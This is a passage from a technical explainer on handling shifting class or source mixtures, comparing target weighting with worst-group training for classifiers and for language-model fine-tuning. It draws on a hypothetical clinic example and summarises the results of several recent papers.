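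They remove implausible distributions by requiring the inputs to match a large unlabelled sample and the class shares to lie within stated intervals. These intervals can come from outside knowledge or from the labelled data. In tests with up to 1,000 labelled examples, the restricted version gave an informative guarantee on every dataset, while the ordinary method did so on only one. The restricted version often needed fewer labelled examples to do this when it used exact class shares instead of intervals.

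The labelled and unlabelled examples in these tests came from the same distribution, so the tests concern scarce labels more than subpopulation shift. Frogner and colleagues also used the true distribution to set the size of the ball, which a developer can't do. For practical use, they suggest the largest ball that still leaves the classifier reasonably confident.

*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) applies a similar restriction to training data from several sources. Group DRO trains for the worst mixture of the sources' inputs and labels together. The newer method takes the inputs from unlabelled target data and trains for the worst mixture of the sources' rules for labelling them. Its worst-case risk was consistently lower than that of both group DRO and ordinary training, because its training excluded inputs that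 the target data don't contain.

### Re-estimating the target during use

A clinic that can monitor its messages can update its estimate instead of relying on one forecast, but it must decide how many recent messages to use. As Lipton and colleagues point out, including older messages reduces sampling error, but they may be out of date. Suppose 100 messages arrive each day, about 40% are urgent, and that share is rising by one percentage point a day. Ignoring uncertainty in the confusion matrix, Model A's estimate has a typical error of 6.7 points with one day of messages, 3.6 with five days and 14.6 with thirty. If the share changed faster, the clinic would need a shorter window, which would make the estimate noisier.

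*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Jiawei Hu and colleagues, 2025) handles sampling noise by combining incoming data with a prior distribution over the class shares, and updates both as data arrive. On two image datasets, the streaming version reduced the KL divergence between the estimated and true shares by up to 12% compared with earlier methods. A version that processes all the data at once reduced it by up to 40%.

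Adapting when nothing has changed can do harm, so Lipton and colleagues recommend testing for a shift first. At the first site, Model A would flag about 31 of every 200 messages. Flagging 66 at the second is far more than chance would explain, but the clinic can't tell from the count alone whether the urgent share rose or the messages changed. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found a related trade-off on streams of images. Using the training shares as a prior worked better when the class shares shifted, while a uniform prior worked better when they didn't.

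Re-estimating the target mixture can work better than building a model to perform equally well under every mixture. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) uses EM to estimate the joint shares of class and attribute from unlabelled target data, then adjusts the model's predictions accordingly. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, ordinary models got worse as the link between class and attribute moved away from its training value, while models designed to ignore the attribute performed about the same throughout. The adapted models outperformed the models that ignored the attribute, particularly when the link was strong in either direction. A strong link makes the attribute useful evidence, provided the model has an estimate of the link's current direction.

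As a rough comparison, suppose 15% of the clinic's messages are urgent for half the year and 40% for the other half. Model A has an average error of 10.5% over the year and Model B about 10.6%. Switching to the better model as soon as the share changes lowers the average to 9.4%, and switching two weeks late each time raises it only to 9.6%. Each switch would have to be nearly 13 weeks late before keeping Model A all year did as well.

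Training for the worst group is still useful when the clinic can't collect target data, when one model has to serve many sites, or when the mixture changes faster than the clinic can measure it. It also helps during the first days at a new site, before enough messages have arrived to estimate the mixture. The clinic could start with Model B, then switch to Model A if the interval for the urgent share falls entirely below 28%.

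## The choice in language-model training

If the clinic wants a model that drafts replies as well as one that sorts messages, it would probably fine-tune a language model on a mixture of data, such as general instructions, medical questions and its own past correspondence. It could match that mixture to the requests it expects, or keep training more on whatever the model does worst. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, where the groups are less clearly defined than languages or kinds of bird and their losses are harder to compare.

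### Groups without classes

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each data source or type of task as a group. In one experiment, the groups are maths problems and general instructions. Groups can also depend on who supplied the data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) groups survey answers by country, because people in different countries may prefer different answers to the same question.

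An example's source or country stays the same throughout training, so a developer can forecast each group's share of future requests. Difficulty can change during training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group maths problems by how often the model currently solves them, so a problem changes group as the model improves. The clinic can forecast that 30% of its messages will be in Spanish, but the share of requests that will be hard for its model depends on how training goes. Target weighting therefore has no obvious target for groups based on difficulty, though worst-group training can still use them.

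Even fixed labels may not match the differences that matter during training. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, compared a small model's gradients on web pages, books, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The gradients formed separate clusters at first but later overlapped, so the researchers regrouped the data by gradient in every epoch and reweighted the new groups. This raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 35.4% to 37.9%, but only for a small model pretrained from scratch. The changing groups would also be hard to use with a known target, because the developer would have to recount the target shares every epoch.

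### Comparing losses across sources

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, and its loss is the average negative log-probability of each token (a word or part of one). This loss depends heavily on how predictable the text is. Suppose the clinic's appointment replies follow a template, while its replies about symptoms vary in wording. The model could have a much higher loss on the symptom replies even when it gives good advice.

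| Type of reply | Current loss | Loss of a model trained only on this type | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 0.45 | 0.25 | **0.20** |
| Symptoms | **1.50** | 1.40 | 0.10 |

Group DRO would concentrate on symptoms, where training can remove only 0.10 of the loss. Subtracting the best achievable loss from each group's loss, as in the excess-loss objective, would make Group DRO concentrate on appointments instead.

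Preference data have a similar problem in a milder form. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, in which a person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so $h = 0$ and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whatever source it came from. The losses can't all fall equally far, though. If people would pick the other response 10% of the time, the lowest achievable average is about 0.33, and if they would do so 30% of the time, it is about 0.61. The source with less agreement soon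 looks like the worst one, even if the model has learned all it can from it.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and receives a reward for each, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then the model's accuracy, which means the same thing for every source, but some tasks are harder than others for any model.

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025) applies the excess-loss remedy to DPO. The method first trains a specialist model on each task, such as being helpful or being harmless, and records its loss. It then trains one general model, giving priority to the tasks where the general model's loss exceeds the specialist's by the most. The AMA-R version changes the weights on the losses, while AMA-S changes how often training draws from each task. For convex losses, the error of both shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$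 over $T$ steps, the same rate as for group DRO. Most of the extra work is in training the specialists, since a developer with ten tasks has to train ten of them before starting on the general model.

### Resampling general data toward a target

A developer who has a small sample of the requests it expects can use that sample to reshape a much larger dataset. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, do this in three steps:

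1. Turn each passage of the general data into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar embeddings into clusters.
2. Find the cluster of each example in the target sample, and count how many fall in each one.
3. To draw a training example, pick a cluster with probability equal to its share of the target sample, then pick a general passage at random from that cluster.

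This is target weighting by sampling, with clusters as the groups, so it needs the usual assumption that text within a cluster has the same distribution in both datasets. Nobody has to label the groups. The model trains on the plentiful general text, and the small sample is used only to set the proportions.

Grangier and colleagues developed the method for pretraining. Their general data contained 34.6 trillion tokens of web text. Most of their models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 120 billion tokens. They used half the questions from several multiple-choice tests as target samples and the other half for evaluation. Among these tests, ARC covers science, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and the reasoning part of RewardBench measures whether a model can tell correct from incorrect solutions to maths and programming problems.

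| Pretraining data | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | MMLU | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mixture | 58.4% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient alignment | 66.2% | 33.3% | 31.0% | 67.4% |
| Classifier | 68.2% | 36.7% | 32.4% | 69.4% |
| Clustered importance sampling | **71.2%** | **38.6%** | **33.4%** | **70.0%** |

The classifier keeps only the general passages that look most like the target, and gradient alignment favours clusters whose gradients resemble those of the target sample. Clustered sampling beat both on every test, although its score of 33.4% on MMLU is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On ARC, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on resampled data outperformed a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the general mixture.

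The models that made these gains did worse on other text. A model aimed at medical papers predicted 97.3% of them better than the general model did, but only 6.1% of ordinary web documents. Aiming at one test could also lower accuracy on another. The model aimed at RewardBench scored 42.4% on ARC Easy, 16 points below the general model. A broader target reduced this risk. When Grangier and colleagues gave ARC, MMLU and RewardBench equal shares of the target, accuracy rose on every test, and the overall average rose from 45.1% to 51.1%.

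Choosing the number of clusters involves the same trade-off as choosing how fine to make the groups. Accuracy on ARC Easy was 65.2% with 64 clusters, 71.2% with about 260,000, and 62.3% with 16.7 million. Large clusters mix dissimilar passages, so the target examples in a cluster may not resemble the general ones. Very small clusters make the counts unreliable. The MMLU sample had only 6,950 questions, so even with 260,000 clusters, most received no weight. Accuracy fell when Grangier and colleagues made the sample even smaller.

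### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model can't redo its pretraining, but may get a similar benefit from a short period of training on well-chosen general text. Grangier and colleagues also trained a model on the general mixture and switched to the resampled data for only the last tenth of the run. It scored 32.9% on MMLU, close to the 33.4% from resampling throughout. Fine-tuning the general model directly on the MMLU sample helped less, giving only 31.0%.

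The advantage shrinks when target data are plentiful. After fine-tuning on 14 million tokens of medical papers, the resampled model had a perplexity of 5.11 on that kind of text, compared with 6.34 for the general model. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) With 2.5 billion tokens, the figures were 4.63 and 4.79.

A fine-tuning dataset is also much smaller than a web crawl, so resampling it can repeat the same examples many times. When Grangier and colleagues cut their general data to 120 billion tokens, each selected passage appeared 22.5 times on average, and the method stopped helping partway through training. If only 1,000 of the clinic's 100,000 general instructions fall in the same clusters as its patients' messages, drawing 20,000 examples from those clusters would repeat each one about 20 times. The clinic could reduce this repetition by using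 larger clusters or by aiming for a mixture partway between the general data and the target, as in the shrinkage methods for classifiers.

### Groups that want different answers

Ramesh and colleagues handle preferences from different populations by minimising the largest DPO loss among the groups. Their algorithm updates the group weights much as group DRO does. It samples groups in proportion to their size, so it divides each loss by the group's share of the data to keep large groups from dominating.

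They also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so one model can answer each group differently. This removes much of the conflict between groups, as a group label would in Holstege and colleagues' regression. But training is limited, so more training on one group still leaves less for the others.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected one was another answer picked at random. They used a version of the method with a squared loss, which is less prone to overfitting than DPO's. Over five runs, worst-group training gave a lower loss and higher accuracy on the country where the model did worst than the same method without adaptive weights, and it narrowed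 the gap between countries.

The weights rose most for the second and fifth groups, on which the model was least accurate before this stage of training. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had 712 questions, more than any other country, while China had 309. In that case, group size is a poor guide to which annotators a model serves badly, because balancing the countries by size would have reduced the weight on Japan, one of the two groups that needed more.

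A simulation with 300 preference pairs and two groups supports this. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each example inversely to its group's size produced a worst-group loss fairly close to that of worst-group training. The gap was larger when the groups also differed in difficulty. When the groups were equal in size, the weights were all the same and had no effect. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little benefit when groups are similar in both size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance. They suggest a mixed objective for developers who also care about the average, but leave open how to tune it.

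### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

Panaganti and colleagues start from a reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimisation. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with Ramesh and colleagues' method but has no connection to it, and its "groups" are sets of responses to one prompt.) The model writes several responses to each problem, and each response gets an advantage

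$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_j$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If every response is right, or every response is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

They sort problems into ten levels according to how often at least one of eight recent attempts succeeded. A problem changes level only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a margin, so that chance doesn't shift it back and forth. The first of their two methods tracks a running average of the loss at each level and multiplies that level's advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with the average. Using the average loss instead of the total keeps common levels from getting more weight merely because they contain more problems.

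The second method changes the number of attempts per problem, keeping the mean at four, and leaves the weights unchanged. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, four attempts have a 34% chance of including a correct answer, and twelve have a 72% chance. Panaganti and colleagues show that gradient noise is lowest when the number of attempts is proportional to the square root of a level's variance. With two equally common levels whose variances are 1 and 9, the best split is two attempts per problem on the first and six on the second, which lowers the average variance by 20% compared with four attempts on each.

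The researchers trained three versions of the Qwen3 model on about 14,000 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Parameters | Ordinary method | Reweighted levels | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Average accuracy per attempt also rose on every benchmark, so concentrating on some difficulty levels didn't lower overall performance. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may slightly inflate the results for every method.

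These results are less relevant to protecting a particular group than the name group DRO suggests. Early in training, the weights favoured problems the model could partly solve over those it never solved. That makes sense, because multiplying an advantage of zero has no effect. The method works mainly as a curriculum, shifting weight to harder problems as the model improves. In a smaller test on the MATH set of maths problems, worst-group accuracy did rise, from 33.9% to 39.6%. But a clinic that wants equal service for Spanish speakers would have to define its groups by language, since Spanish messages could be spread over every difficulty level.

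### When the worst source keeps changing

When training data comes from several sources, the source the model does worst on can change during training. Zang and colleagues counted these changes using smoothed losses or rewards. Per 1,000 training steps, the worst source changed an average of 41 times in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in reinforcement learning. The counts varied between runs, from 3 to 124 in supervised fine-tuning, and some changes may be noise when two sources have nearly equal losses.

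Testing the model on every source at each step would identify the current worst one, but it would be slow. Zang and colleagues use only the loss on the batch the model has just trained on. This makes choosing the next source a bandit problem. The algorithm gets new information about a source only by training on it, and its loss estimates for the others go out of date.

Their method keeps a discounted count of how often it has recently drawn from each source. For source $k$ at step $t$,

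$$N_k = \sum_{\tau \le t} \beta^{t-\tau}\,\mathbf{1}\{k_\tau = k\},$$

where $k_\tau$ is the source drawn at step $\tau$ and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. A running average of the source's losses, $\hat\mu_k$, uses the same discounts. The method then picks the source with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \frac{b}{\sqrt{N_k}}.$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and $b$ controls its size. Each step without a draw from source $k$ shrinks $N_k$ and raises the bonus, so the method eventually samples that source again.

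For two sources and 1,000 steps, their theory suggests a $\beta$ of about 0.978, which halves a neglected source's count every 31 steps. Suppose one source has an estimated loss of 1.00 and a bonus of 0.10, and the other has 0.90 and 0.15. The method picks the first because its total is 1.10 and the second's is 1.05. If the first source's total stays at 1.10, then after 31 steps the second source's bonus will have grown to 0.21, bringing its total to 1.11, and the method will check it again.

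The method adds random noise to the bonuses so that a batch can mix several sources, because a large batch from one source might make the model forget the others. It also samples the sources more evenly at first, when the loss estimates are unreliable. The method hardly slows training. In one comparison, each step took 21.94 seconds, against 21.90 with uniform sampling.

The "regret" in the paper's title differs from the excess loss discussed earlier. It compares the worst-source loss at each step with the lowest worst-source loss any one model could reach:

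$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k R_k(\theta_t) - T \min_\theta \max_k R_k(\theta).$$

Earlier analyses took the maximum after adding up each source's losses over time. If two sources alternate, with one at a loss of 1 while the other is at 0, each averages 0.5, but the worst loss at every step is 1. The stricter measure, which takes the maximum at each step, is harder to reduce. For convex losses and $K$ sources, the average gap after $T$ steps shrinks roughly in proportion to $(K/T)^{1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with four times for the usual measure. Zang and colleagues prove that no method with the same limited information can do much better. Like the guarantees for group DRO, this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

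### Results across three kinds of training

Zang and colleagues compared their sampler with uniform sampling of the sources. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained on maths and general instructions, then tested on school maths problems and on following explicit instructions. The preference data covered code, science and multilingual questions. For reinforcement learning, they ran one experiment on three kinds of puzzle and another on four categories of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

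| Training | Model | Lowest source accuracy, uniform → adaptive | Average accuracy, uniform → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15% → 28.52% | 39.36% → 37.89% |
| Supervised | Llama3.1-8B | 22.07% → 24.22% | 25.98% → 25.29% |
| Preferences | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76% → 79.33% | 80.53% → 81.59% |
| Preferences | Llama3.2-3B | 73.79% → 77.42% | 81.06% → 81.88% |
| Reinforcement, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89% → 21.81% | 28.98% → 28.74% |
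| Reinforcement, CommonsenseQA | GLM4-9B | 77.91% → 84.88% | 84.08% → 87.74% |

The adaptive sampler raised the lowest accuracy in all six settings. The evidence is strongest for preferences with Qwen2.5-3B, the only setting repeated with different random seeds. There, the lowest accuracy was higher with the adaptive sampler in all three matched runs, by an average of 2.57 points with a standard deviation of 1.04.

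Other methods sometimes did better. On the same preference data, AMA-S reached a minimum of 80.25% and an average of 82.35% with Qwen2.5-3B, but it required training three specialists first. With Llama3.2-3B, a fixed mixture with weights derived from estimates of the specialists' losses reached a minimum of 80.24%, nearly three points above the adaptive sampler. The same method gave Qwen2.5-3B a minimum of 75.00%, below uniform sampling. A fixed mixture can evidently work well even when the worst source changes, but the right mixture may differ between models.

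The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, so the effect on larger models is unknown. No experiment had more than four sources, and a developer with dozens would have to devote more of its training to checking on them.

### Why the average fell in one case and rose in another

With only two sources, the average and the minimum determine the higher score. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the weaker task rose by 1.4 points, but accuracy on the stronger one fell from 51.6% to 47.3%. With GLM4-9B on CommonsenseQA, both the average and the minimum rose.

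One likely reason is how much the sources have in common. The CommonsenseQA categories divide up a single kind of question, so practice on social situations may also help with physical ones. Maths and following instructions overlap less, and because the training budget was fixed, each extra example of one replaced an example of the other.

The signal that guides the sampler may matter too. In reinforcement learning, the sampler uses the reward, which is close to what the test measures. In supervised fine-tuning, it uses the raw loss, with no baseline subtracted. One of the two sources was clearly harder to predict token by token, so the sampler may have drawn more heavily on it whether or not the model had more to learn from it. An alternative sampler that drew more heavily on sources whose loss was falling raised Qwen2.5-7B's minimum to 27.73% and its average to 40.72%, so raising the minimum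 didn't require lowering the average. With Llama3.1-8B, however, it raised the average and lowered the minimum.

Reinforcement learning also loses less than supervised training does by neglecting a source the model has mastered. If all the responses to a question are correct, the advantages are zero, so skipping the question loses nothing. Supervised training still gets some signal from a response the model can already produce, because it can always raise that response's probability further.

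Zang and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and their puzzle results only partly fit the first. The three puzzles are quite different from one another, and the average barely changed for two Qwen models but rose by 3.2 points for Llama3.2-1B.

Chance may also explain some of the contrast. The supervised scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 512 per task. If each task had 512 questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained seven correct answers on the weaker task and lost 22 on the stronger one. Most of the minimum scores on CommonsenseQA match whole numbers out of 86, so GLM4-9B's seven-point gain probably came from six more correct answers. A score based on 86 questions has a standard error of about four points. The direction of the contrast is more convincing than its size, because the average score fell in supervised fine-tuning for all three models tested and rose on CommonsenseQA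 for all four.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same language model both ways and tests the results on a stated target mixture. Grangier and colleagues train toward known targets but don't include worst-group training. Ramesh and colleagues compare worst-group training with importance weighting only in a simulation, where the weights balance the groups and the methods are judged on their worst group. Zang and colleagues derive their fixed mixture from estimated losses, so it doesn't reflect expected use either.

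Their supervised results allow a rough calculation if a developer knows how often each task will come up. In the table, the same task is assumed to be the weaker one under both methods.

| Model | Weaker task, uniform → adaptive | Stronger task, uniform → adaptive | Share of weaker task at which adaptive sampling wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.9% → 24.0% | 36.7% → 29.9% | Above 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% → 28.5% | 51.6% → 47.3% | Above 76% |
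| Llama3.1-8B | 22.1% → 24.2% | 29.9% → 26.4% | Above 62% |

If the two tasks were equally common in use, uniform sampling would give more correct answers with all three models. The thresholds are imprecise because the test sets are small. Neither method trained for the shares in the last column, so a developer who expected the weaker task to make up 80% of requests could train on that mixture directly and might do better than with either method.
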